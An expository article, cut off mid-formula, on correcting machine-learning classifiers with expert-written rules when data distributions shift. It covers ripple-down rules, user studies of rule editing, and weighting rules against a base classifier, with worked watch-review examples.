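# Correcting a classifier with human-written rules when the data change

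## What rule feedback is, and how data distributions change

Rule feedback is a way of correcting a classifier, a program trained on human-labeled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. When a person sees the classifier get a case wrong, they write a short if-then rule that applies to every later case that meets its conditions. The idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s. People now use it mainly when the inputs to a deployed classifier differ from its training data, which is a common problem.

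Suppose a company trains a classifier to separate positive from negative film reviews and then runs it on watch reviews. A customer writes, "Unpredictable. Fast by noon, slow by bedtime." The classifier marks this complaint as positive because "unpredictable" tends to be praise in film reviews. Turney used almost this example in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*: the adjective can be favourable in "unpredictable plot" and unfavourable in "unpredictable steering". An employee who notices the mistake can give the right class for this one review, "negative", which is label feedback, or she can give a rule, such as "if a review contains the word 'unpredictable', then it is negative".

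In Nikitin and Kaski's *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (2021), ten people wrote rules for a classifier that was trained on film reviews and then applied to product reviews, including reviews of watches. Some rules checked for a single word, such as "funny". Others were regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several wordings, such as "it's the best" and "it is the best". The expert is the person who gives the feedback, whatever their training, and the base classifier is the model before any rule feedback.

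### Rules, coverage and precision

A rule has a clause, which is a set of conditions that must all hold, and a conclusion, which is a class. *FROTE* (Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for retraining a model to fit such rules. Each condition in its rules consists of an attribute, an operator and a value. One example clause requires age below 29, marital status single and income above 150,000. The conclusion can also be a probability distribution over the classes, so that an expert can express doubt, but the paper mostly works with rules that name one class.

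The coverage of a rule is the set of cases that satisfy its clause. For a clause s and a dataset D of inputs x with true classes y:

cov(s, D) = { (x, y) in D : x satisfies s }

The true class y plays no part in that test, so anyone can work out a rule's coverage on data without labels. Precision does need the labels. It is the share of the covered cases for which the rule's class is the true one. Ten invented watch reviews are enough to compute both for the rule about "unpredictable":

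| No. | Review | True class | Base classifier | Covered by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpredictable. Fast by noon, slow by bedtime. | negative | positive | yes |
| 2 | Battery life is unpredictable. | negative | positive | yes |
| 3 | Unpredictable clasp, awful strap. | negative | negative | yes |
| 4 | In an unpredictable world, it keeps perfect time. | positive | positive | yes |
| 5 | Lovely dial, light on the wrist. | positive | positive | no |
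| 6 | Stopped after a week. | negative | positive | no |
| 7 | Beautiful, and accurate to the second. | positive | positive | no |
| 8 | A dull grey finish, just as I wanted. | positive | negative | no |
| 9 | Cheap, ugly and always late. | negative | negative | no |
| 10 | My father loves it. | positive | positive | no |

The rule's coverage is reviews 1 to 4. Three of those four are negative, so its precision is 75%. An override is a case in which the rule changes the base classifier's prediction. The rule correctly overrides the classifier on reviews 1 and 2, but wrongly overrides it on review 4, where the classifier was already right. Review 3 counts towards the precision but is not an override, because the rule leaves the prediction unchanged. If the company always follows the rule where it applies, correct predictions rise from six to seven out of ten. Reviews 6 and 8 stay wrong because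 the rule does not cover them.

A rule's coverage and precision depend on the data it is applied to. On film reviews, the same clause will match a lot of praise for plots, probably with poor precision.

### What a correction implies about cases nobody has seen

A label gives the answer for one case and can affect others only through training. The label "negative" doesn't show whether the error came from "unpredictable", "noon" or the clipped sentences, so the training procedure has to infer that from many labels.

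Feature feedback provides more information because the expert marks the parts of the input that matter, such as the words "underwhelming" or "horrible" in a film review. The marks direct the training procedure to the evidence, but they don't determine the class of later reviews that contain the same words. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) tested whether such marks help on other kinds of text. They trained ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, on film reviews in which annotators had marked the relevant spans. In one version, the system first selected spans and then classified each text from those alone. On other film reviews, accuracy was about the same without the marks (93.2%) as with them (93.1%). With the marks, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 84.2% on Amazon product reviews and from 79.0% to 94.7% on Yelp reviews. There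 was no such gain on tweets.

The benefit also did not carry over to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. As a possible reason, Katakkar and colleagues note that annotators had marked about 21% of the film-review vocabulary at least once, compared with about 80% of the inference vocabulary. If nearly any word can be evidence, and the same word can point to entailment in one sentence pair and contradiction in another, marking words does little to narrow down the evidence.

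A rule goes further than a marked word because it assigns a class to every case it covers, including cases that do not exist yet. This makes rules useful but also risky, since a wrong rule can spoil every case it covers, not just one training example as a wrong label does.

*Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes observation-level feedback, which concerns particular data points, from domain-level feedback, which is conceptual. For example, a radiologist gives observation-level feedback by annotating X-ray scans and domain-level feedback by describing the region of interest. Rules are domain-level feedback. Feature feedback is harder to categorize because an expert can attach it to a single case or state it in general, and the survey includes examples of both.

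### Covariate shift and concept shift

The source distribution is the one that produced the base classifier's training data. The target distribution is the one the classifier now faces, and any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Write X for the input and Y for its true class. The joint distribution factors as

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

and either factor can move.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, so different inputs become common while the correct class for each input stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that works on recordings of coughs. Once a provider offers it as a phone application, people cough into their own phones, and the recordings no longer resemble the training set.

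In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input now has a different correct class. Alkan and colleagues give the example of a lender that lowers its minimum age for loans. The applicants may have the same incomes and debts as before, but the lender should now accept some it used to refuse. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a supervised model estimates.

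Training on old labels can cause errors after either shift. After a covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but they belong to inputs that differ from the new ones. A classifier can do well on film reviews by relying on habits of film reviewers, and training on film labels does not penalise this. After a concept shift, some of the old labels are now wrong. If the lender's files contain thousands of refusals of 22-year-olds, a classifier retrained on them will learn the abandoned policy again, and adding more of the same data will make the problem worse.

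Alkan and colleagues point out that relabelling the historical data by hand is expensive. Labelling only new cases leaves the deployed model inaccurate until enough of them accumulate, and a company with a live system often cannot choose which cases come in. For reviews, each product type adds more labelling, and Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, call annotation for every domain of interest impractical.

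Fresh labels can still be useful. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on data from one US state and tested them on another. In their public-insurance dataset, tuning a small network on 32 labelled cases from the new state improved performance by 1.2 percentage points on average over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the worst 500. Rules should be compared with this approach, since 32 labels are easy to collect in many settings.

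The kind of shift can depend on what information the input contains. In the watch review example, if the input is the full text, hardly anything about the right class has changed, because "unpredictable plot" is praise anywhere. This is covariate shift. If the input only lists which words occur, with no record of the product, then an input containing "unpredictable" is more likely to be positive among films and negative among watches, which is concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives a similar example. Newspapers in two cities may sort identical articles into local and world news, but the right class depends on where the newspaper is, which the article does not contain. Zeng and colleagues think such missing variables are why concept shift is so common in tabular data, while covariate shift dominates in computer vision, where people label the same picture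 consistently.

There is a further difficulty, which Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state precisely. Earlier theory bounds a classifier's error on the target roughly like this:

target error ≤ source error + covariate shift + concept shift

The last term is an average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, where f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the correct labels for input x under the source and the target. But if x never occurs in the source, f_S(x) could take any value, so no amount of source data can determine the average. For example, if the source contains only film reviews and the target contains watch reviews, there is no answer to whether the correct class of a watch review has "changed".

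Chen and Xia repair the definition by pairing source inputs with target inputs. They choose the pairing that minimizes a penalty that grows with distance, plus an entropy term that makes the best pairing unique. They then define concept shift as the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs. Since most pairs join near neighbours, this compares a target case with the source cases most like it. The shift can be measured from labelled samples of both distributions. This does not provide the right class for a region with no labelled data, but an expert who knows the region can provide it with a rule.

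### The feedback loop

One correction is rarely enough, and Nikitin and Kaski describe the process as a cycle. A batch of new data arrives, and the model predicts a class for each item. The expert checks some of the predictions and finds mistakes. To correct a mistake, she writes a rule or revises an earlier one. The system takes the rule into account, and the next batch arrives.

In the watch review example, the expert sees after the first turn of the loop that her rule has made review 4 negative, although its writer is happy with the watch and only calls the world unpredictable. She narrows the clause so that the text must contain "unpredictable" but not "unpredictable world". The rule then covers only reviews 1 to 3, its precision rises to 3/3, and eight of the ten predictions are correct. However, she has fitted the new clause to only ten reviews, and the next one may well use "unpredictable"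 to describe something other than the watch, as in "For an unpredictable climber like me".

Someone has to decide which predictions the expert checks, and an error outside that subset never leads to a rule. Nikitin and Kaski do not address this choice. The update step can also take several forms. Chen and colleagues sort updates by what the engineer changes: the dataset, the loss function that training minimises, or the model's parameters. For example, given a rule that all individuals under 18 should get a negative label, an engineer can turn it into a function that labels a large pool of unlabelled cases, and then train on them. Nikitin and Kaski instead keep the rules alongside the base classifier and take a weighted combination of the two.

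Some updates require no retraining. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), the detector has a memory bank that represents what normal items look like, and corrections edit the bank directly. Earlier anomaly detectors mostly used expert feedback to reweight or re-optimise the model, so an expert had to wait for an engineer. With the editable bank, the quality engineers who already review the errors can make the corrections themselves. They correct particular misclassified samples, so this is closer to label feedback than to rules.

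### From expert systems to rules as evidence

An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, usually by applying stored if-then rules. Getting the specialist's knowledge into the program was hard from the start. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in a book on the medical system MYCIN, describes how the earlier chemistry program DENDRAL had the atomic weight of carbon written into a function that programmers had to rewrite whenever a new element came up. MYCIN kept its knowledge in separate rules, and *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes a component that let experts update them. But these were rules of thumb, and according to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, they left out the disease models that justified them, which made them harder to understand and modify. Nikitin and Kaski list the difficulty of eliciting consistent sets of rules among the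 main reasons expert systems lost popularity. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* reports more success with 18 general practitioners, who spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions and found they could agree on draft knowledge bases. This was an informal trial, however, and did not show that people could keep a rule base consistent for years.

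A later idea was to drop the requirement that rules be consistent. A rule that is sometimes wrong can still carry information, so a statistical model can treat it as noisy evidence. In Snorkel, which Ratner and colleagues presented in 2017, experts write labelling rules that may overlap and disagree, and a model estimates the rules' accuracies and correlations, then produces probabilistic labels for training. Nikitin and Kaski treat each rule as a weak learner, a simple predictor that is useful mainly in combination with others. Alkan and colleagues still require consistency. They count two rules as conflicting when the rules cover some of the same cases but reach different conclusions, and they want every conflict resolved before training begins, by removing the shared cases from both rules, writing a new rule with a mixed conclusion, or sending the experts back to agree. In their conclusion,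 Nikitin and Kaski present their method as resolving the knowledge-acquisition problem of expert systems, but earlier in the paper they acknowledge that they did not design it to deal with inconsistent rules. The more modest claim seems right, because weighting contradictory rules only determines how much each one counts and doesn't remove the contradiction.

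## How people write and revise rules after seeing an error

The designer of a rule-feedback tool decides what the expert sees when a prediction is wrong and what she can change. At a minimum, she sees the case and the predicted class. Some tools also show the right class, the rule or keywords behind the prediction, and a running score of her rules' accuracy on labelled data. She may then write a rule from scratch or revise an earlier one, as the participants in Nikitin and Kaski's studies did. In other tools, she edits rules that a program learned from data, or only accepts or rejects the rules it proposes.

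### Edit operations

There are only a few ways to change a clause. Adding a condition can remove cases from the coverage but never bring any in. For a clause s, a further condition c and a dataset D:

cov(s and c, D) ⊆ cov(s, D)

Deleting a condition widens a clause's coverage. Changing a threshold or an operator also changes which cases the clause covers. For example, a clause from Alkan and colleagues requires age below 29, single status and income above 150,000. If the expert lowers 29 to 26, the clause no longer covers single high earners aged 26 to 28. If she instead changes "below 29" to "at most 29", it also covers 29-year-olds who meet the other two conditions. She can also keep the clause and change the class it predicts, which leaves the coverage unchanged and, with two classes, changes the precision from p to 1 − p.

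Changing a rule's clause can raise or lower its precision. Among the ten watch reviews, the rule "if a review contains 'unpredictable', then it is negative" had a precision of 75%. Adding the condition "contains 'clasp'" leaves only review 3 and raises precision to 100%. If the added condition is "contains 'world'" instead, the rule covers only review 4, which is positive, and precision falls to zero.

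Many rule editors display several rules together as a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which each path from top to bottom is one rule. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) let people insert, delete and update parts of such a tree. They measure how much two trees differ by their tree edit distance, the number of these operations needed to turn one into the other.

### Ripple-down rules

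When an expert edits a rule in place, the new version may misclassify cases that the old one got right, and she may not remember those cases. Ripple-down rules avoid this by leaving the old rule unchanged and attaching the correction as an exception.

According to the annotated list of papers *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton and Jansen argued in 1990 that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. Instead, experts justify that the conclusion is correct, and they do so in a particular context. If they are right, nobody can extract a complete rule base from an expert in advance, and experts have to supply the rules one case at a time.

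Each case passes down through the rules, and the last rule it satisfies determines its class. If the expert disagrees with that class, the program shows her the new case beside the stored case that prompted the failed rule. She must name a condition that is true of the new case but false of the stored one. The program then adds a rule with that condition and the correct class beneath the failed rule, and stores the new case with the added rule.

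Suppose the watch company adds this method to its base classifier and keeps the classifier's prediction whenever no rule applies. The classifier marks review 1, "Unpredictable. Fast by noon, slow by bedtime", as positive. To correct this error, the expert writes rule 1, "if the text contains 'unpredictable', then negative", and the program stores review 1 with the rule.

Rule 1 then wrongly labels review 4 ("In an unpredictable world, it keeps perfect time.") as negative. The expert compares reviews 4 and 1. The program would reject "contains 'unpredictable'" as a condition because both reviews contain that word. She picks "contains 'perfect time'", which becomes the condition for rule 2, an exception to rule 1.

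Review 11, a later complaint, reads: "Unpredictable: perfect time on Monday, ten minutes slow by Friday." It satisfies rule 1 and then rule 2, so the classifier labels it positive. The expert compares it with review 4, the case stored with rule 2, and chooses the condition "contains 'slow'".

| Rule | Place | Condition | Class | Stored case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top | contains "unpredictable" | negative | review 1 |
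| 2 | exception to rule 1 | contains "perfect time" | positive | review 4 |
| 3 | exception to rule 2 | contains "slow" | negative | review 11 |

Rule 3 can only affect texts that already satisfy rules 1 and 2. A review that praises a "slow, elegant sweep of the second hand" reaches rule 3 only if it also contains "unpredictable" and "perfect time". So the expert can write a crude condition without worrying about all the data or knowing the rest of the rule base.

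However, the check protects only the one stored case, not the other cases that the failed rule was handling correctly. For example, rule 1 correctly classified "Unpredictable, and never near perfect time" as negative, but rule 2 makes it positive, and nobody notices the error until someone reads that prediction. Each exception also applies in only one part of the structure, so if "slow" signals a complaint in other parts, the expert has to add it again in each of them.

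Compton, Edwards and colleagues (1992), in *Ripple down rules*, developed the technique with medical laboratory data in mind. They considered this the most successful area for medical expert systems, but still found that acquiring and maintaining the knowledge were major problems. The method depends on an expert who keeps reading the output, which a pathologist who signs off laboratory reports may do anyway. In other settings, the program could take on some of the search for errors by picking out doubtful cases for an expert to check. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes work towards a system that recognises when a case is beyond its competence and requests help. It follows an earlier attempt to do this using the structure of ripple-down rules.

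### What kind of rule people can state

With ripple-down rules, the expert supplies very little at a time, usually one distinguishing condition. A theory from the psychology of decision making suggests that people may already decide in a similar way. Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators describe many human judgements as fast-and-frugal trees, in which a person considers one question at a time. At least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision, and every answer to the last question does.

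The three rules in the table form such a tree. If the text doesn't contain "unpredictable", the classifier's prediction stands. If it contains "unpredictable" but not "perfect time", it is negative. If it contains both, it is negative when it also contains "slow" and positive otherwise. A fast-and-frugal tree with n questions has n + 1 endings, while a full tree, where every path includes all n questions, has 2ⁿ. With five questions, that is 6 endings compared with 32. The form is easy to break. If the expert attaches a second exception to rule 1 for the "unpredictable climber", both answers to the "perfect time" question lead to another question.

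Applied to rule feedback, the theory predicts that people will name a few conditions in order of importance and base the decision on one of the first. They should find it harder to state rules that weigh many conditions against each other. If so, a tool that prompts experts for short clauses loses little of what they could have stated.

In *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007) let people give feedback in any form. They gave 13 students without a computer science background printed emails, pens and a large table. The 122 emails came from one employee of the energy company Enron, who had sorted them into four folders. Two learning algorithms had predicted a folder for each email, and each printout explained the prediction with the rule that applied, a list of influential keywords, or a similar email from the training data. The students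 spent 15 minutes with each type of explanation. They corrected the folders they thought were wrong and said or wrote whatever they thought would improve the predictions.

They were generous with advice. Stumpf and colleagues sorted it into 331 suggestions:

| Suggestion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use different words or other features | 175 | 53% |
| Change the weight of a feature | 39 | 12% |
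| Extract features differently, for example recognise web addresses | 34 | 10% |
| Combine features | 17 | 5% |
| Use relations, for example between an email and its reply | 14 | 4% |
| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 52 | 16% |

People mostly named single cues and seldom combined them, as the hypothesis predicts. One student volunteered a complete rule with two conditions: file an email under Enron News if it contains "changes" and "policy". But the type of explanation students saw clearly affected their suggestions. Of the suggestions about weights, 69% came in response to keyword explanations, which rank words by weight. Of the suggestions to combine features, 63% came in response to explanations by similar email. People using a tool that displays rules will probably suggest rules, whatever form their own reasoning takes.

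Much of the advice could not be written as a clause. One student wanted an email filed under Enron News because the company's chairman had sent it, but a list of the words in an email doesn't show who the chairman is. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could absorb 27% of the suggestions fairly directly and another 24% with more difficulty, because these relied on common-sense knowledge. They estimated that the rest would need further research in machine learning. Language models have since made much of that common-sense knowledge available to programs, so the estimate applies only to what was possible in 2007.

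The students' corrections were also sometimes wrong. They disagreed with the predicted folder 28% of the time (22% correctly and 6% incorrectly), so about one disagreement in five was a mistake. "Correctly" here means that they agreed with the Enron employee, who had his own filing habits and may have misfiled some emails.

Nine of the 13 students ranked the rule explanations as the easiest to understand, and seven liked them best. Only four could use the similar-email explanations to work out where a new email would go. The keyword explanations also listed words that counted against the chosen folder, and no student said anything good about those words.

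### Editing rules that a program learned

An expert who starts from a learned rule doesn't have to think of the conditions herself, which matters because some errors are much easier to notice than others. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues interviewed six researchers and developers who write rules for extracting information from text (*A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics*, 2019). The interviewees found it fairly easy to fix a rule that fires where it shouldn't. They found it harder to improve recall, the share of the cases in a class that the rules find, because a rule writer has to imagine all the other ways to say the same thing.

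Yang and colleagues built RulesLearner, a tool that starts with 188 rules a neural network learned from labelled sentences. An expert can sort the rules by precision or recall and see up to four correct and four incorrect matches for each. She can also add or drop conditions and see which sentences the rule starts or stops covering. She then approves the rules she trusts, and the tool assigns a sentence to the class if any approved rule covers it.

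The task in the test was to find sentences about communication between the parties to a contract. The distribution shift was real, since the 28,174 training sentences came from IBM's own procurement contracts and the 1,259 test sentences came from other companies' contracts. Four engineers used the learned rules. Two more wrote rules from scratch in the same interface, one with experience comparable to that of the first four and one with over ten years of experience. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

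The best of the four tool users scored 0.55 and the next best 0.39, against 0.22 for the comparable engineer without learned rules and 0.56 for the veteran. A standard neural network for text, an LSTM, scored between 0.36 and 0.44 depending on its size. (The paper's introduction and results section mistakenly present these two scores as the size of the improvement over the LSTM.) The weakest tool user's rules scored 0.78 on IBM's contracts but 0.11 on the other companies'. She had no experience with this category of sentence, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she relied on the training score on her screen. Experts who see a running score on old data may thus neglect the knowledge they were asked to contribute.

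*HEIDL* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) apparently describes the same study and adds figures that make it look less favourable. The four people averaged 0.32 individually, below the LSTM. Pooling their approved rules raised the score to an average of 0.46 for pairs and 0.52 for groups of three, and to 0.55 for all four. But the original 188 rules, with the weights the network had given them and no human editing, scored 0.67 on the same test, higher than every edited set and the veteran.

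The people had a harder job than the network because they had to produce a short list of unweighted rules that a colleague could read. Each person ended up with five to eight rules. When a program picked the best few rules by training performance, the result was 0.41. A team of experts chose a better short list than the program did, but a single expert, on average, chose a worse one. The study doesn't support the stronger claim that editing improved on what the machine had learned, and it can't settle much either way because it had only four people and one task.

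AIMEE, the AI Model Explorer and Editor, uses rules to change a learned model, whereas the approved rules in RulesLearner replace it. The tool describes a trained model's decision boundaries as rules, which the user can edit, for instance when a regulation on loans has changed and no new training data exist yet. According to the demonstration paper, *AIMEE* (2022), the edited rules alter the old training data so that a retrained model reflects the change. Piorkowski and colleagues (2023), in *AIMEE*, ran two exploratory user studies with a total of 23 participants, who interpreted the rules correctly and described both benefits and drawbacks of working with them. These findings agree with the students' preference for rules in the email study, but they concern people's understanding of the rules more than the quality of their edits.

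### Rules people prefer to more accurate ones

To study the edits more closely, Chen, Bai and colleagues first asked 14 university students to build decision trees for three tasks: predicting whether a person has a high income, whether a house has a high price and whether a patient has heart disease. Each student started with a "guideline" tree that the researchers had derived from data. The students could see their current tree's accuracy on the screen, and they thought aloud as they worked.

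Most of them preferred their own logic to the guideline, even though the guideline was more accurate. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic". This preference could help when the data change, since a rule that makes sense to a person may be less tied to the quirks of one dataset. It could equally lead people to keep rules that are plausible but wrong.

The students knew that age or blood pressure mattered but not where to set the threshold, and they tried values around a first guess to see whether accuracy changed. Several rounds of small edits often brought little improvement, and some students then discarded the tree and started again. The students wanted help with thresholds and advice on the tree's structure that kept the core of what they had written.

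Chen, Bai and colleagues built a tool, CoExplain, to provide this. It translates the person's tree into a neural network that computes the same thing. A test such as x ≥ τ becomes a unit with the output σ(x − τ), where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. If p and q are the outputs of two tests on the same path, the network combines them as

p AND q = max(0, p + q − 1)

which equals 1 only if both are 1. Paths that lead to the same class add up, with a ceiling of 1. Ordinary training can then adjust the thresholds while everything else stays fixed. If the person allows changes to the structure as well, training minimises

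L = L_data + λ_b · L_behaviour + λ_t · L_structure

The first term penalises errors on labelled data. The second penalises predictions that differ from the person's tree, and the third keeps the tree edit distance small. The person sets the weights λ_b and λ_t with two on-screen sliders, so she decides how far the program may depart from her version. Afterwards the program turns the network back into a tree, which she can accept in whole or in part.

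The main experiment had 43 participants in three groups. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third used CoExplain. The researchers divided each dataset into two distributions, trained the model on one, and gave participants a guideline tree from the other, which was the target distribution.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
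| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline tree | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edits per task | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Editing time in minutes | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Editing moved the model towards the target and away from its original data. The gains on the guideline data were large, but the overall difference between the groups on that measure was not statistically significant. People who edited also predicted the model's decisions better. On heart disease, without looking at the explanation, those who had edited by hand were right 89.2% of the time and those who had edited with CoExplain 84.4%, compared with 60.5% for readers. Part of this advantage is to be expected, because the editors were predicting a model that followed rules they had just written.

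Participants accepted 89.74% of CoExplain's edits. The edits may have been good, or people may have deferred to the program. One participant said that the program kept rejecting the age condition, "so maybe I should just follow the AI". Another objected when the program dropped bedrooms and bathrooms from his house-price rules.

The experiment provides limited evidence about how people correct errors, for two reasons. The 14 students of the first study appear to be the hand-editing group of the second, so the experiment is not an independent check on the earlier findings. The participants also had the guideline tree from the start, so they had to put a known rule into a model, which is easier than working out from a few mistakes what the rule should be.

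The second point also affects a comparison with label feedback. On the heart disease data, Chen, Bai and colleagues calculated that a model would need 148 labels from the guideline distribution to match CoExplain. At 6.6 seconds per label, labeling would take about 16 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes for editing. But the guideline tree also produced those labels, so the calculation shows that someone who already has a good rule should provide the rule rather than 148 examples of it. A lender with a new minimum age already has such a rule, but a reader of watch reviews usually doesn't.

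### Spending effort on rules or on labels

When nobody knows the rule in advance, a program can search for candidate rules and an expert can judge them. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano (2024) built such a system, INTERVAL, in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances*, and used it to compare rules with labels under the same budget.

INTERVAL first trains a classifier on the labels and rules it has. It then selects an unlabelled text from a group where the classifier is uncertain, and the expert gives the right class. Next, it searches for rules that assign this class to the text, cover at least 100 unlabelled texts and have a precision of at least 75% on the few labelled ones. The expert accepts or rejects the best candidates. For a news item about the Indian prime minister, labelled "World", she might accept "contains 'prime minister'" and reject "contains 'international'",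 because that word is also common in business news. INTERVAL uses the accepted rules to label all the texts they cover, then retrains the classifier.

The conditions can also go beyond the words of the text. The program gives a language model the review followed by "Overall, the experience is" and a blank, and uses the likely fillers as features. "Stopped after a week", review 6 in the watch example, contains no obvious word of complaint, but a language model may well fill the blank with "terrible". A rule about that filler would then cover this review and many others that share no words with it.

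The experiments covered six text datasets, including spam, film reviews and news topics, and started with 20 labelled examples per class. With 100 queries, half for labels and half for rules, INTERVAL reached an average F1 of 82.8. The best method that used all 100 queries for well-chosen labels reached 76.1, while INTERVAL reached 76.2 with only ten queries. With queries for rules alone, INTERVAL scored 78.2, so combining labels and rules worked better than using either alone.

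Judging a rule may take longer than labelling a text, so Karamanolakis and colleagues increased the effort they assumed for each rule until the advantage of using rules disappeared. On average, a rule could take as much effort as 5.2 labels before that happened. The limit was 2 labels for sorting questions by type and 9 for Yelp reviews. One rule per labelled text brought most of the benefit. A second raised the score only slightly, to 83.0, and allowing up to five lowered it to 82.1 because the extra candidates were redundant or less accurate.

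Rules that experts had written in advance, without this guidance, did about as well as the 100 extra labels. Combined with the same starting labels, these rules gave an average of 76.8. They did better than the extra labels on three datasets and worse on the other three.

Karamanolakis and colleagues also tested whether rule writers should aim for precision or coverage. They trained more than 1,000 combinations per dataset from different subsets of expert rules, then fitted weights to see which property better predicted the final classifier's score. Precision carried more weight on all six datasets, from 0.54 on news topics to 1.00 on text-message spam. Missing cases were the main difficulty for the contract engineers, but they were using RulesLearner, where a sentence that no rule covered was missed. INTERVAL uses the cases the rules do cover to train a classifier, which can then label the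 rest. An expert whose rules work alongside a classifier can therefore keep them narrow.

The experts in these experiments were simulated by a program that accepted a rule if its precision on the whole unlabelled set, calculated from the hidden true labels, exceeded a threshold. A person deciding about "international" doesn't have those labels. The test texts also came from the same datasets as the training texts, so the results don't cover distribution shift.

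The time needed for each rule was also an assumption. The engineers in the contract study took about 30 minutes to produce five to eight rules, or roughly four to six minutes each. At 6.6 seconds a label, they could have labeled 34 to 55 examples in the time each rule took, far above INTERVAL's limit of 9. Accepting or rejecting one proposed rule, shown with an example, should be much quicker than searching through 188 of them and editing the best. Measuring how much quicker would require timing real experts, whom Karamanolakis and colleagues considered too expensive for a definitive evaluation.

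## Weighting human rules against a trained classifier

A program that combines expert-written rules with a base classifier needs a policy for when the two disagree. The simplest policy is to always follow the rule. On the ten watch reviews, this policy overrode the classifier correctly twice and wrongly once. Nikitin and Kaski instead turn the rules into a second classifier and average its output with the base classifier's. A rule then shifts the predicted probability and overrides the base classifier only if the shift is large enough.

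### From a set of rules to a probability

Take a task with two classes and write 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The base classifier, C_hist, gives each case x a probability that its class is 1. Nikitin and Kaski calculate a second probability from the rules:

C_feedback(x) = σ( Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · sim(xᵢ, x) · θᵢ )

The sum runs over all the rules. For rule number i:

- fᵢ(x) is the rule's output for the case x.
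- xᵢ is the case that the expert was correcting when she gave the rule, and sim(xᵢ, x) measures how similar x is to it.
- θᵢ is the rule's weight, which the program learns from data.

The function σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. In their simulation, they use the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, a sum of 2 into 0.88 and a sum of −2 into 0.12. The final output is a weighted average of the two probabilities:

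C(x) = α · C_hist(x) + (1 − α) · C_feedback(x)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and the predicted class is 1 if C(x) exceeds 0.5. The higher α is, the less the rules matter.

Each rule is a weak learner, so it only has to be somewhat informative. Random forests and gradient boosting also combine many weak predictors into a stronger one, but they learn these predictors from the training data, whereas an expert can write a rule about something the training data don't contain.

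Nikitin and Kaski do not specify how to code the rules' outputs as numbers in the formula. If the positive class were coded as 1 and the negative class as 0, rules for the negative class would have no effect. The rule "if a review contains 'unpredictable', then it is negative" would add 0 to the sum, the same as a rule that doesn't cover the review. With positive weights, the sum could then never fall below 0, nor C_feedback below 0.5. Their study of product reviews collected 281 rules, 142 of them for the negative class.

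A code with three values avoids this. If the rule covers the case, the output is +1 when the rule's class is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the rule doesn't cover the case, the output is 0. Karamanolakis and colleagues make the same distinction by defining a rule to return either a class or a symbol that means "not covered".

Suppose the rule about "unpredictable" has weight 2, and a second rule, "if a review contains 'lovely', then it is positive", has weight 1.2. Both cover the review "Lovely dial, unpredictable hands". If the similarities are 1, the sum is −2 + 1.2 = −0.8, and C_feedback is 0.31. The two rules contradict each other, and the one with more weight determines the sign of the sum, but the sum is closer to zero than the −2 that rule would give alone.

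If no rule covers a case, the sum is 0 and C_feedback is 0.5. The average then simplifies to

C(x) − 0.5 = α · (C_hist(x) − 0.5)

so the predicted class stays the same for any α above 0. The probability still changes. At α = 0.3, a base prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.62, even though nobody has written a rule about that case. Anyone who uses C(x) as a measure of confidence, for example to pick out doubtful cases for an expert, has to allow for this.

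A rule could also return a probability, with 0.5 meaning "no opinion". Each rule without an opinion would then add half its weight to the sum. A hundred such rules with a weight of 0.1 each would add up to 5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.99. Subtracting 0.5 from each output before weighting it prevents this.

The similarity term can limit a rule to cases like the one that prompted it. If a film review has a similarity of 0.1 to the watch review that the expert corrected, the rule about "unpredictable" contributes −0.2 instead of −2, and C_feedback is 0.45 instead of 0.12. This reduces the harm a crude rule can do in dissimilar cases, but it also reduces the benefit of a rule that the expert meant to be general. In the simulation, Nikitin and Kaski set the similarity to 1 for every pair of cases, and they report no experiment with any other choice, so their results don't show whether the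 similarity term helps.

### Learning the weights

The program learns the weights by gradient descent, which means that it changes them in small steps that reduce the error on labelled cases. For a case with true class y, the error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −y · log C(x) − (1 − y) · log(1 − C(x))

This is small when C(x) is close to y and grows without limit as C(x) approaches the wrong class. With the sigmoid, the gradient for the weight of rule i is

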